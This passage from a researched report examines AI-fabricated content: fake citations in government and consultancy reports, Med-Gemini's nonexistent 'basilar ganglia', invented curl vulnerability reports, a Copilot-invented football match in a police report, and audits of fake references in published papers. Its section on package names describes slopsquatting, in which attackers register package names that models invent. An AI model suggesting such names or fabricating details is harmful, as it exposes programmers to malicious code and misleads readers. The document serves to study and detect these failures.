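Officials or consultants said the false references in five of the six documents hadn't affected the substance. This is believable when a conclusion rests on other evidence. Newfoundland's health department argued that the staffing plan's long-term value lay in its forecasting model, and a fake paper about nurses' pay doesn't change a forecast of how many nurses the province will need. Similarly, Deloitte's analysis of computer code in Australia didn't depend on a book about the rule of law.

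Describing a fabricated citation as a formatting error is less believable when the claim had no other support. The staffing plan cited a nonexistent paper attributed to MacLeod for the claim that financial incentives cost less in the long run than recruiting and training new staff. Without that paper, the claim needs another source or must be removed. Kennedy's report cited a paper attributed to Farber for its claim that doctors overprescribe in 25% to 40% of mild asthma cases. Farber had done similar research, but it covered a single insurance programme in Texas, with data from 2011 to 2015. He said it couldn't support a national claim, so correcting the format of the reference wouldn't have helped.

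Some of the real scholarship contradicted the positions it was cited to support. Deloitte had used Carney's article to justify design principles for the welfare system, although the article criticises overly restrictive conditions on welfare. Haug said that his book on inclusion was, if anything, an argument against closing and centralising schools. Rudge told the Associated Press, in a story carried by Newsday, that the made-up court quotation misstated the law to a government that relied on the report.

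In defending the Tromsø proposal, PwC concluded that the invented works hadn't influenced it because the city council had already decided in 2021 that it wanted fewer and larger schools. That is probably true, but it means that the research chapter didn't influence the proposal either. A local politician, Barbara Vögele, suspected that the authors had started from a conclusion and been asked to support it. Their use of ChatGPT, with the text first and the sources afterwards, fits her suspicion. If writers add references only after deciding what to say, removing the references won't change the conclusion, whether or not it is sound.

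False references can also be a sign of wider carelessness. iTromsø later reported about 100 calculation errors in the school documents and several pages copied from old research. The Newfoundland education minister pointed out that only about 3% of the Accord's sources were fake, but that figure covered only the fakes already identified, and it counted all sources equally, whether they supported a major recommendation or a passing remark. A proper test would be to list every claim that cited a fake source and identify what supports it now. In its letter to the Australian government, Deloitte lists the kinds of correction it made and states that the findings haven't changed, but it doesn't go through the claims one by one.

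## Case reports of false technical details

A reader who doubts a citation can search for its title, a name or a number, but checking a brain structure, a crash report or a football match first requires working out what would settle the question. A search is sometimes enough, but in other cases only the people who were there know the answer.

### A part of the brain that doesn't exist

In May 2024 Google researchers published a paper introducing Med-Gemini, an AI model for medicine, with examples of its work on brain scans. Futurism's *Heads, Shoulders, Knees, and Basilar Ganglia* describes one example, in which the model identified an "old left basilar ganglia infarct". An infarct is tissue that has died after losing its blood supply.

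The brain has basal ganglia and a basilar artery, but no basilar ganglia. The basal ganglia are clusters of nerve cells deep in the brain that help control movement. The basilar artery carries blood to the brainstem. Strokes can affect either, so both terms appear in reports on head scans. The words "old", "left" and "infarct" are also ordinary in such reports, so the only error is the ending of one adjective, "basilar" instead of "basal".

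According to The Verge's account, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, nobody at Google caught the mistake in the paper or in a blog post about the model. More than a year after the paper came out, Bryan Moore, a neurologist and AI researcher, noticed the mistake and told the company. InsideHook's *Google’s Medical AI Hallucinated a Nonexistent Part of the Brain* reports that Google first changed the blog post without announcing it, then added a caption. The caption describes "basilar" as a common mis-transcription of "basal" that the model had learned from its training data, "though the meaning of the report is unchanged".

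Google's explanation is believable, because radiologists dictate many of their reports and the two words sound alike. "Ganglia" identifies the intended structure, and so does "left", since the basilar artery is a single vessel that runs up the middle. If Google is right, the model copied a human slip, and a specialist might correct it without noticing, as most people do with a misspelling. Experts could then have approved the line without being misled about the patient. But a reader who knows less anatomy might take the phrase to mean the artery, and doctors usually treat strokes in the two places very differently. Doctors have also missed planted errors in experiments, so a hospital can't count on them to correct every one.

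Moore apparently caught the error just by reading. A neurologist knows the main parts of the brain, but no lawyer knows the name of every case, so people in the court cases nearly always had to look something up. Experts should be better at spotting false terms by reading when the vocabulary is small enough to memorise, though this error still lasted over a year in a paper that other specialists had presumably read.

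### Invented flaws in curl

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet. Brockmeier (2026), in *Open source security in spite of AI*, reports an estimate by Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, that up to 30 billion copies are in use. In 2019 the project began to pay people who reported vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could exploit, and it eventually offered up to $10,000 for the worst. People therefore had a reason to ask a chatbot for a flaw and send in whatever it produced.

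In *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*, Stenberg describes a December 2023 report of a supposed buffer overflow, in which a program copies data into a space that is too small and overwrites adjacent memory. The report was neatly written, included a proposed fix and came from a user with a decent record. It didn't strike Stenberg as wrong. Within 19 minutes he had read the code three times without finding the overflow, so he asked the reporter where it was. The reporter replied with more invented answers, and Stenberg closed the report that afternoon.

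According to a commenter on Stenberg's post, the code used strcpy, a copying function known for causing overflows, but other lines checked the length first. A search for the function would have seemed to confirm the report. Stenberg had to follow the code's logic to see that the report was wrong, much as a lawyer has to read an opinion to find out that it doesn't contain the rule a brief attributes to it.

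*HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit* (evilginx, 2025), a more elaborate report from May 2025, described an attack on curl's code for HTTP/3, the newest version of the protocol that browsers use to fetch web pages. A browser can fetch many items over one connection, each in its own stream. In the supposed attack, a malicious server declares that stream 3 depends on stream 7 and stream 7 on stream 3. This circular dependency makes curl corrupt its memory and crash, and may let the attacker run code on the victim's computer.

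The report included code for the server and output from gdb, a tool for inspecting a program as it runs. According to the output, the program crashed in a function called `ngtcp2_http3_handle_priority_frame`. One of the processor's registers, which hold the values it is working on, supposedly contained 4141414141414141. 41 is the hexadecimal code for the letter A, which the malicious server sends in long runs. Security testers often do this so that they can recognise their own data in a program's memory.

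Some of these details came close to real ones. A later curl advisory, *CVE-2026-9545*, shows that curl can use two libraries for HTTP/3, ngtcp2 and nghttp3. The first manages the connection, and the second handles HTTP/3 itself. The invented function's name starts with "ngtcp2" but describes a job for nghttp3, so it is a blend, like "basilar ganglia". Stream dependencies are also real, but they belong to HTTP/2, and RFC Editor's *Extensible Prioritization Scheme for HTTP* explains that the standard now discourages them even there. The base specification of HTTP/3 has no priority system, according to HTTP/3 explained's *Prioritization*, and the separate scheme that now provides one is much simpler.

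The report also contained cruder signs of fabrication. The crash output appeared under the heading "Expected Output", an odd label for a crash that had already happened. The patch, a file of changes to existing code, identified two versions of a file as 1a2b3c4 and d4e5f6a, whereas these codes look random in a real patch. Stenberg still found the report credible at first, and in a conference talk in 2026 he said he had "wasted far too much time" on it.

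The curl team exposed the false vulnerability report by trying to use its patch. Purdy (2025) reports in *Open source project curl is sick of users submitting “AI slop” vulnerabilities* that the patch didn't fit the latest versions of the Python tool it was supposed to modify. When the team asked about this, the reporter supplied no new patch and explained what a cyclic dependency is, which nobody had asked. The functions he cited weren't in the underlying libraries. Stenberg (2026) lists the gdb session, the crash and the register contents as also false in the slides for his talk, *Open Source Security in spite of AI*.

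### Reproduction as a check

To reproduce a flaw, a maintainer follows the reporter's steps and sees whether the program fails in the same way. If it does, nobody has to trust the reporter. But some flaws appear only in certain versions or with certain settings, so maintainers have to read the code before they can safely dismiss a report they can't reproduce.

By contrast, curl's *HTTP/2 stream-dependency tree UAF* (June 2026) describes a real flaw in the same area, in how curl handled HTTP/2 stream dependencies. The advisory names the settings and functions involved and gives the order in which a program has to call the functions. When a program does so, curl tries to use memory it has already freed, and standard memory-checking tools report an error. An expert judging by subject alone would have had little reason to believe this report over the one from evilginx.

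Reproducing a reported flaw takes a lot of time, however. In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg (2025) estimated that each report took three or four people 30 minutes to three hours each, for a total of 1.5 to 12 hours. By early July 2025, only about 5% of that year's reports had turned out to be genuine. On those figures, the curl team spent 30 to 240 hours on reports for every real vulnerability. Some members had only about three hours a week for curl.

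The team could not rely on a report's appearance to save most of that time. Stenberg learned some signs of a chatbot, such as politeness, perfect English and too many bullet points, but these only show that somebody used AI, perhaps just to translate. The project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026. Stenberg (2026) reports in *High-Quality Chaos* that by April nearly all reports involved AI, but invented flaws were no longer a problem and the team was confirming 15–16% of reports as vulnerabilities. A maintainer who still rejected every polite report with bullet points would have missed real vulnerabilities.

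False details haven't disappeared entirely. Stenberg (2026) describes a later batch of 45 AI findings. The team classed 36 as ordinary bugs and about 11% as vulnerabilities. One was completely wrong. It had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have introduced the vulnerability it described.

The curl reports are fairly direct evidence that fabricated details can convince an expert who reads them carefully. Stenberg read both of these reports and took them seriously. The team didn't accept them because its procedure requires more than reading a report.

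### Package names

Programmers build on packages, ready-made pieces of code that they install from public registries. To install a package from PyPI, Python's main registry, a programmer runs one command with the package's name. Language models that write code suggest these names, some of which are wrong.

An attacker can register a package name that a model has invented and publish malicious code under it. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) describes this attack, called slopsquatting, as a descendant of typosquatting, in which attackers register names a letter or two away from popular ones and wait for typing errors. A fabricated citation has no effect until somebody relies on it, but a programmer who follows the model's instructions installs whatever is registered under the name.

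Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, used 300 prompts to test a system for catching invented Python packages. The system produced code with no invented packages in 76% of runs. Half of the invented names they flagged, including pil, faiss, tabula and haystack, were already on PyPI as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects.

These names look right because programmers have probably seen them in working code, which uses them to load libraries rather than install them. Python programs load Pillow, a popular image library, with "import PIL", but the name to install is "pillow". Similarly, programs load a search library as "faiss", but people usually install it as "faiss-cpu".

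Querying the registry is free and takes about a second. If nobody has registered the name, the installation fails and the programmer knows something is wrong. If somebody has, the installation succeeds, whether the package is the right one, a harmless lookalike or an attack. Installing a wrong package this way resembles following a borrowed identifier in a reference, where the link works but leads to a different paper. It is also easier to arrange, because anybody can add a package to PyPI but not a decision to the *Federal Supplement*.

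Raj and Sahu therefore added a second check, a program that classifies each package by ten features of its name and PyPI record. This is also a kind of plausibility check, but it uses information from outside the text that a programmer would seldom look at.

Slopsquatting works best if models keep inventing the same package names, because the attacker has to know which ones to register. Invented references mostly change from one request to the next, but package names are much shorter, which probably leaves less room for variation. Raj and Sahu found that when one model failed, a backup from the same family also failed about 84% of the time. They recommend a backup from a different family, though they don't conclude that the two models invented the same names.

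### A football match that never happened

On 6 November 2025 the English club Aston Villa played the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham. West Midlands Police had recommended barring the visiting supporters, and the city's safety advisory group, which advises on the licensing of large events, had agreed on 16 October. After public criticism, the group asked the police for a written report so it could reconsider. The report, for a meeting on 24 October, listed Maccabi's most recent match in Britain as a Europa Conference League match against West Ham United on 9 November 2023.

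The government's chief inspector of police, Cooke (2026), confirmed in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* that there was no such match. It was plausible, though, because West Ham did have a European match that evening and had won the Conference League the season before. But that win had moved them up to the Europa League, where they beat Olympiacos of Greece 1–0 on 9 November.

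John Mann, the government's adviser on antisemitism, gave MPs the correct result in the Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). He chairs a Leeds United supporters' group and had attended Maccabi's last actual match in Britain, against Chelsea. He also pointed out that the police could have discovered the mistake by doing what anyone worried about the supporters' behaviour in London two years earlier would have done, which was to ask the Metropolitan Police what happened and learn that there was no match.

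In the Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Chief Constable Craig Guildford said that an officer had searched the national system for football intelligence, found nothing relevant and turned to the web. Paul Kohler, an MP, asked why the officer hadn't stopped after the first search. The lawyer in *Mata* had made a similar choice when he couldn't find Varghese. The officer had a better excuse, because the system also held nothing on Maccabi's real matches in Britain, where no one had recorded any incidents. A blank result could therefore mean a quiet match or no match at all, but a published list of match results would have quickly shown which.

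According to the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), Guildford first attributed the error to "social media scraping", then to a Google search, and told MPs that the force didn't use AI. Six weeks after his first answer, he wrote to say that the error had come from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. Officers had used Copilot without authorisation, and he hadn't known about it when he gave evidence.

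The false match seems to have first reached the advisory group in the written report. If so, it can't have caused the original decision to exclude the supporters. But senior officers approved that report without catching the error. The MPs concluded that the force had failed to do even basic checks and that the advisory group hadn't challenged the evidence enough. This looks mostly like neglect. But Cooke also found that the police gave too much weight to information that fitted their view of Maccabi's supporters (confirmation bias), so some officers may have read the claims and found them convincing.

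### Claims with nothing to look up

Cooke found seven other statements in the police report that were wrong, exaggerated or unsupported, mostly about disorder around a match between Maccabi and Ajax in Amsterdam in 2024. Readers could not have checked these against a list of match results. The police wrote, for example, that the Dutch had deployed 5,000 officers. Dutch commanders told Cooke's inspectors that the number was 1,200 and that they had mentioned 5,000 only in connection with a match in Paris. The police also accused Maccabi supporters of throwing members of the public into the river. According to the Dutch police, the one person thrown into a canal was a Maccabi supporter.

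To check such claims, inspectors had to question the Dutch commanders and read official Dutch reports. Their wider inquiry into the match covered about 200 documents and 20 interviews, but they couldn't establish what the Dutch had told West Midlands Police at an online meeting on 1 October. Nobody had recorded the meeting, and the officer who attended had thrown away his handwritten notes after writing them up in an email.

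It is also unclear which of these claims came from a language model. The MPs saw confidential evidence that some of the key claims about Amsterdam came from Copilot, but Guildford called the figure of 5,000 a "professional assumption". A reader of the finished report couldn't have told whether AI had invented a claim or a person had misheard a number or exaggerated.

| Claim | Check that can expose it | Cost | What remains uncertain |
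| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A court case exists | Search by volume and page | Minutes | Whether it supports the argument |
| A brain structure exists | Anatomical reference book | A minute | Whether this patient's scan shows damage there |
| curl crashes | Search the code and repeat the steps | Up to 12 hours of work | Whether the flaw appears under other conditions |
| A package exists | Query the registry | A second | Whether it is the intended package |
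| Two clubs played | List of results | A minute | Very little |
| A police force deployed 5,000 officers | Ask the force | Days or weeks | Whether its records and memories are right |

Readers could catch "basilar ganglia" with a reference book only because the term itself was wrong. If Med-Gemini had written "old left basal ganglia infarct" about a healthy patient, the terminology would have been correct, and readers could have found the error only by looking at the scan. Hospitals keep scans, so that check is possible.

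Much of a clinical note has no such record behind it. Suppose software drafts a note from a doctor's conversation with a patient and adds that the patient has had no chest pain. The sentence has no unusual terms, and patients say this every day. A colleague who reads it a month later can compare it with a recording if the clinic kept one. Otherwise they can only ask the doctor and the patient, who may not remember. A policy memo that summarises an unrecorded phone call has the same problem. The author could easily check it that day, while the people involved still remember what they said, but a later reader may have no way to check it.

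## Audits of published papers

Scientific papers are the best place to estimate how common fabrications are because databases list most of the papers that researchers cite, whereas nobody can look up what a patient said in an unrecorded consultation. By the largest estimate, between 0.2% and 1.9% of references were fake in August 2025, depending on the archive. The made-up base rate of 1% in the earlier calculation about plausibility reading falls within that range.

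### Counting the excess

The estimate comes from Zhao and colleagues, who examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four archives. Three hold preprints, which authors post without waiting for peer review: arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and the humanities). The fourth, PubMed Central, holds journal articles in medicine and biology.

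Nobody could check all the failed searches by hand, so the researchers estimate the total number of fake references in seven steps, without deciding whether any particular reference is fake.

1. A program extracts each reference and picks out its title.
2. It searches for the title in an index that combines two large databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. This finds 95.1% of references.
3. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, removes websites, news articles and other non-academic sources from the rest, which leaves 2.33% unmatched.
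4. The program extracts the remaining titles again, more carefully, and repeats the search. Now 1.54% are unmatched.
5. It looks these up in Google Scholar and accepts any reference with a clear record there, or with a title that several papers cite.
6. The researchers calculate the share still unmatched at each date. It was fairly stable until late 2022, when ChatGPT came out, so they take that level as the normal rate of misprints and gaps in the databases.
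7. They subtract the normal rate from the later rates. The difference is the excess.

In its simplest form, the estimate for one month is

H = N × (u − u₀)

N is the number of references that month, u is the share unmatched and u₀ is the share unmatched before language models. If an archive gains a million references in a month and the unmatched share has risen from 0.5% to 0.9%, the method attributes 4,000 of the 9,000 unmatched references to language models, but can't identify them individually.

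| Archive | References examined | Estimated fake share, August 2025 | Estimated fakes that month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| arXiv | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 19.2 million (a 10% sample of papers) | 0.27% | 8,140 (apparently scaled up to the whole archive) |

The data end in August 2025. If the trends continued to December, the four archives gained 146,932 fake references in 2025.

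The method assumes that nothing else raised the unmatched share after 2022. That could be wrong if, for example, authors began to cite more very recent work that the databases hadn't indexed yet. But language models are probably the main cause, because the excess is larger in the arXiv subfields whose abstracts show more signs of AI-assisted writing (a correlation of 0.44), and the same pattern holds for individual papers.

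Other features of the method make the estimate too low. It checks only titles, so a real title with invented authors counts as a real reference. Step 5 also accepts a fake once several papers have cited it. This matters more over time, because Google Scholar creates entries for works it has found only in other papers' reference lists. Zhao and colleagues found that the share of references with such an entry and no traceable publication has grown steeply since 2024. A reader who looks up a fake reference on Google Scholar may find an entry for it and stop checking.

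The steepest growth began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release, although many researchers were already using language models to write in early 2023. Publication delays can't explain the gap on arXiv, where papers usually appear within days. Zhao and colleagues suggest that authors began to get references from models in large numbers only when AI search and research assistants arrived. If so, tools that should have reduced wholly invented references may have increased their total number, because more people relied on models for references.

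### A few fakes in many papers

Most of the affected papers contain only a few fakes. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by 0.1. Heavily affected papers are more common on SSRN, where the same two shares rose by 7.4 and 2.0 points.

Spot checks can easily miss a fake reference when the rest of the list is real. If one of 40 references is fake, a reader who looks up five at random has a 12.5% chance of finding it.

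Authors who cite fakes tend to be less experienced. On arXiv, the last authors on these papers had published 62% fewer papers by 2022 than last authors on comparable papers. A third had published none, and on SSRN half had published none. Small teams also have higher rates of fake citations than large ones. Perhaps experienced authors recognise that a cited paper doesn't exist, and a large team may be more likely to include someone who does. But experienced authors may also ask models for references less often because they already know what to cite, and the data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

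### Moderators and journals

arXiv's moderators, with help from screening software, reject some submissions before they appear. Zhao and colleagues had access to 30,981 rejected manuscripts, in which an estimated 2.2% of references were fake by August 2025, several times the rate in accepted ones. Even so, an estimated 78.8% of the fakes got through. The moderators don't systematically check reference lists, so they probably stopped the other 21.2% by rejecting weak papers for other reasons.

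The researchers traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions in PubMed Central and found that 85.3% of the fake references were still there. Each published paper had gone through editors and usually at least two reviewers. Nobody knows why the rest of the fakes disappeared. A reviewer may have objected, or the authors may have found the mistake or cut the passage.

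The 85.3% figure applies only to papers published in journals. If reviewers notice a fake and recommend rejection, the paper never enters the comparison, so journals may stop more fakes than the figure suggests.

More prestigious journals have only a slightly lower rate of fabricated references. The rate is markedly lower in the top tenth of journals by impact and markedly higher in the bottom tenth, but among the rest it varies between 0.11% and 0.24% with no clear trend. If reviewers at better journals checked references more carefully, the rate should fall steadily as impact rises.

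### The Lancet audit

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University led another large audit, published as a letter in *The Lancet* in May 2026. His team identified individual fakes instead of estimating an excess. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), a program compared references from 2.5 million papers in PubMed Central's open-access collection with the records their identifiers led to. When a reference didn't match its record, the program searched four databases for the title and counted the reference as fabricated if none of them had it.

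| Period | Papers with at least one fabricated reference |
| --- | --- |
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 |

In total, the team found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, according to CIDRAP and *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references*, a release from the University of Eastern Finland, which took part in the audit. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* gives 4,406 references, probably because two digits were swapped.

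These numbers are far smaller than those of Zhao and colleagues for the same archive. The Lancet audit found about 51 fabricated references per 10,000 papers at the end of 2025. The excess method's rate of 0.27%, at an average of 51 references per paper, comes to nearly 1,400 per 10,000 papers, about 27 times as many.

The most likely reason is that the Lancet audit checked only references with a PubMed identifier. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) reports that 97.1 million of the 125.6 million references had one. A paper that doesn't exist has no PubMed identifier of its own, so most fakes are probably among the 28.5 million references the audit excluded. A commenter on Retraction Watch argues that the fakes with identifiers got them from publishers' software, which matched each one to a real paper with similar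 details. About 1.2% of the excluded references would have to be fake to account for the whole gap, which seems possible. The excess method may also count some real references that are hard to find, so the true number could lie between the two estimates.

The audit also has errors. In a check of 500 records, 91% of the references the program flagged as fabricated were fabricated. Nobody measured how many fabrications it missed. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, told Retraction Watch that the letter left out considerable detail about its methods.

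The worst example is a 2025 paper on techniques for redirecting urine after surgery, in which 18 of 30 references were fabricated. According to the audit team, each fake fit the narrow subject, named real urologists and was dated 2023 or 2024. Looking up three of the 30 at random would have given a 95% chance of finding at least one fake. The journal's reviewers and editors therefore almost certainly didn't check the sources, but they may have read the list and found the urologists' names reassuring.

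By February 2026, publishers had taken no action on more than 98% of the affected papers. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, two former editors of medical journals, want journals to retract any paper with a hallucinated reference, because authors are responsible for everything in their papers and retractions would make others check more carefully. David Resnik, who studies research integrity at the US National Institutes of Health, thinks retraction should depend on how much the results rely on the reference. Topaz agrees with Resnik. Most of the affected papers had only one or two fake references, and he thinks many were honest mistakes by people who didn't verify the references a model gave them.

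### Why the conference audits disagree

Two audits of NeurIPS 2025 papers for fake citations reached very different totals. GPTZero scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 accepted papers and listed fakes in 53, or 1.1%. In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) found at least two likely fakes in about one paper in twenty, which would be about 265 papers, not counting those with a single fake.

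GPTZero says it found hundreds of fake references and chose to publish 100 of them in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, by Shmatko, Adam and colleagues. The company sells the program it used, so it benefits from alarm about fake references. But a member of its staff checked each of the 100 examples, and anyone can look them up.

The audits also disagree partly because they define a fake differently. Russinovich and colleagues count a real paper with a substantially wrong author list as a hallucination, but ignore a wrong year or venue. Xu and colleagues, who also audited published papers, looked only for titles that match no real work. One reference on GPTZero's list attributes a real paper, "WebVoyager", to "John Doe and Jane Smith". Any audit that matches only titles, including the excess method, would miss it.

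The effect may be large at USENIX Security, a computer security conference. Xu and colleagues found 11 affected papers there from 2020 to 2025, while Russinovich and colleagues' rate of one in twenty implies about 22 in 2025 alone. Wrong author lists probably account for much of the difference. Some false alarms are also possible, because databases cover USENIX's own papers incompletely. Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026) noticed this problem when they audited four supercomputing conferences in *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*.

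Checking by hand makes an even bigger difference. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) audited 17,842 papers from ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three leading conferences on language processing. Their program flagged a reference if matching its title to the closest one in its databases meant changing more than 10% of the characters, or more than seven in a 70-character title. The program flagged 2,950 papers, but the researchers confirmed fakes in only 295 after searching for the cited works by hand. For 2024, it flagged 1,035 papers and they confirmed fakes in 20.

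| Year | Papers the program flagged | Papers with confirmed fakes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | 14.3% | 0.28% |
| 2025 | 18.1% | 2.59% |

On the program's figures alone, little changed between the two years. The confirmed share rose ninefold.

İlter (2026), in *The 17% Gap*, shows what can happen without that step. İlter's program failed to trace 17% of the references in 50 surveys of AI research, and İlter called this a sign that the literature was decaying. But the paper's own breakdown puts 78.5% of the failures down to garbled text from PDF files. Only 48 of the 5,514 references, or 0.9%, resembled nothing in the databases. İlter has since changed the title to *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*

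Publishers' databases can also be wrong. *Testing Our Foundations*, the audit of computing education, examined 828 references whose listed authors didn't seem to match the cited work. In 229 of them, the reference was correct in the printed paper but garbled in the publisher's database. Such errors matter to authors because some conferences now reject papers over fabricated citations. According to *HALLMARK* (2026), a study of reference-checking programs, the AI conference ICLR used one on its 2026 submissions and reported a significant rate of false alarms.

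| Audit | What the software flags | What counts as fake | Final check | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shmatko and colleagues | Anything it can't find online | Signs of AI invention, including added or missing authors | Company staff | 1.1% of NeurIPS 2025 papers, from a partial list |
| Xu and colleagues | Titles less than 90% similar to a real one | Untraceable works and seriously wrong details | 16 assistants, with at least two checks of each reference | 1.6% of papers at eight AI and security conferences in 2025 |
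| *Testing Our Foundations* | Unmatched titles and ill-fitting authors | Demonstrably false details and no valid record of the work | Repeated searches by hand | 2.3% of papers at one education conference in 2026 |
| Sakai and colleagues | Titles less than 90% similar, in references that mention arXiv or these conferences | No such work, or at least two main details wrong | Searches by hand, up to the first fake in each paper | 3.7% of EMNLP 2025 papers |
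| Bienz and colleagues | Anything short of a perfect match | A title that doesn't exist at the cited place | Searches by hand | 3.7% of papers at four supercomputing conferences in 2025 |
| Russinovich and colleagues | Anything that several databases can't resolve | No such work, or a largely wrong author list | Web search | About 5% of NeurIPS and USENIX Security 2025 papers, with at least two fakes each |
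| İlter | Titles less than 50% similar, and dead DOIs | The same | None for individual references | 17% of references in 50 surveys |

The results also differ because the audits cover different fields and years, so the table can't show the effect of method alone.

Some untraceable references don't come from language models. Xu and colleagues found that between 0.76% and 0.98% of papers had an invalid reference in each year from 2020 to 2024. A USENIX Security 2022 paper, published before ChatGPT existed, cited "Heimdallr: Scalable enclaves for modular applications" as part of a 2021 conference whose proceedings don't contain it. If about 0.9% of papers would have had such a reference anyway, the roughly 235 affected papers in 2025 are only about 105 more than expected. Bienz and colleagues found no fakes in the 2021 proceedings of their four conferences, perhaps because they ignored minor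 errors or had fewer papers.

All of these audits may miss fakes, and nobody knows how many. Xu and colleagues checked 400 of the references that their program had accepted and found none invalid, but a sample of that size could still contain no fakes if 0.7% of the accepted references were fake. With 2.2 million references, that would be about 15,000 fakes, or 20 times the 739 they confirmed.

A fabricated citation can also get past a reviewer who only checks that its title exists. Bienz and colleagues looked up one cited paper that wasn't at the cited location and found its title on ResearchGate, a website where anyone can post papers. The document had empty figures and bullet points instead of paragraphs, and someone had uploaded it on the day of the citing paper's submission deadline.

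### References that nobody read

The audits show that fabrications survive review, but mostly not whether reviewers looked at them.

The exceptions are references with placeholders, which stand in for details the writer means to add later. Two references in one NeurIPS paper list "Firstname Lastname and Others" as authors, and one in another paper lists "Author Song and AnotherAuthor Zhang". Ansari classified only two of the 100 references as unfilled templates, but at least eight, in five papers, have a placeholder for an author or an identifier.

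The EFL reference, the convincing fake from the start of this report, comes from one of those five papers. The same reference list contains 12 more of GPTZero's examples, three of which have arXiv numbers ending in "XXXX". A reviewer who read the list closely enough to be persuaded by the famous names in the EFL reference should also have noticed the Xs, so the quality of that fake probably didn't help it get through review.

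Placeholder names also appear in the reference lists of journal articles. The commenter on Retraction Watch searched reference lists for works by both "Doe J" and "Smith J" and reports finding more than 300 suspicious articles. A 2025 materials science paper among them had at least nine references that appeared to be fake.

The NeurIPS board told Goldman (2026), for *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*, that in 2025 it had instructed reviewers to flag hallucinations. If experts miss crude fakes only because nobody tells them to look, the instruction should have worked. But such a general instruction is weaker than a request to go through the reference list, and the board didn't say how many fakes reviewers had flagged.

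The board also said that a wrong reference doesn't necessarily invalidate a paper, since an author may have given a model a partial description of a real work and asked it to format the reference. This seems to have happened at least once. GPTZero had listed a reference to "Mineclip: Multimodal neural exploration of clip latents for automatic video annotation", by Mehdi Azabou and others. The researchers who cited it replied that they had meant "Mine your own view", a real paper of which Azabou is the first author. They apparently knew which work they wanted to cite but didn't read the reference before it was published.

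The placeholders are better evidence about authors than about reviewers, because the authors had every chance to see them. GPTZero scanned the accepted papers, and authors prepare a final version after review, so an author could have added "Firstname Lastname" after the reviewers had finished.

GPTZero's earlier scan of ICLR 2026 avoids this problem because the papers were still under review. It found more than 50 hallucinations that each paper's three to five reviewers had missed. Bienz and colleagues mention a sample of 300 ICLR submissions in which 60 contained at least one hallucination. That 20% rate is far higher than the 1.1% among accepted NeurIPS papers, as expected if reviewers reject most papers with fakes, whether or not they notice the references. But the two figures come from different conferences, and GPTZero published only some of its NeurIPS findings. A proper test would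 track one set of submissions and their reviewers' comments through review, and count the fakes in both the rejected and accepted papers.

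## Surveys of checking habits and the evidence of copied misprints

No one has followed reviewers' comments through a whole round of review in this way, but Xu and colleagues asked researchers how they check references. They posted a questionnaire on social media and emailed it to 300 people picked at random from the programme committees and author lists of leading conferences. Of the 97 people who replied, Xu and colleagues excluded three who claimed to verify every detail of every reference but also admitted that they often paste references in unchecked.

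The remaining 94 are a small and rather junior group. Only 17 were faculty, 13 were undergraduates, and 30 answered the questions about reviewing.

### What researchers report

| Question | Who answered | Answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do you check the reference section when you review? | 30 reviewers | 7 carefully, 18 by skimming, 5 not at all |
| Have you clicked a DOI in a submission to see whether the paper exists? | 30 reviewers | 2 frequently, 13 occasionally, 9 rarely, 6 never |
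| Have you ever suspected fake references in a submission? | 30 reviewers | 6 yes, 24 no |
| Have you ever pasted in a BibTeX entry without checking it? | All 94 | 13 often, 26 rarely, 55 never |
| Do you verify a perfect-looking reference from an AI tool? | 75 users of AI | 65 always, 10 only in some cases |

Xu and colleagues report that 76.7% of the 30 reviewers they surveyed don't check references thoroughly. That figure combines five who don't look at the references with 18 who skim them, so 25 of the 30 say they at least glance at the list. With so few people, the true figure could be anywhere from about 59% to 88%, even if the 30 were a random sample of reviewers.

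Asked what they look for in a reference list, 28 reviewers chose missing related work and only 10 chose whether the cited papers exist. A reviewer who is checking whether a particular paper is on the list has little reason to stop at a title they don't recognise.

The 80% who have never suspected a fake may not have been careless. If 1.6% of papers contain an invalid reference, as Xu and colleagues found for 2025, a reviewer of 20 papers has a 72% chance of never having received one. The chance is probably lower, since rejected submissions seem to contain more fakes than accepted papers.

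Even the reviewers who check "carefully" may not look anything up. At most two of those seven often click on DOIs, though some may search for titles instead. The audits also cast doubt on how well they check. If each reviewer had a 23% chance of checking well enough to catch fakes, at least one of two reviewers would do so for 41% of papers. But about 85% of the fake references in bioRxiv preprints remained after journal review. The comparison is rough because it mixes biology with computing and leaves out papers that journals rejected.

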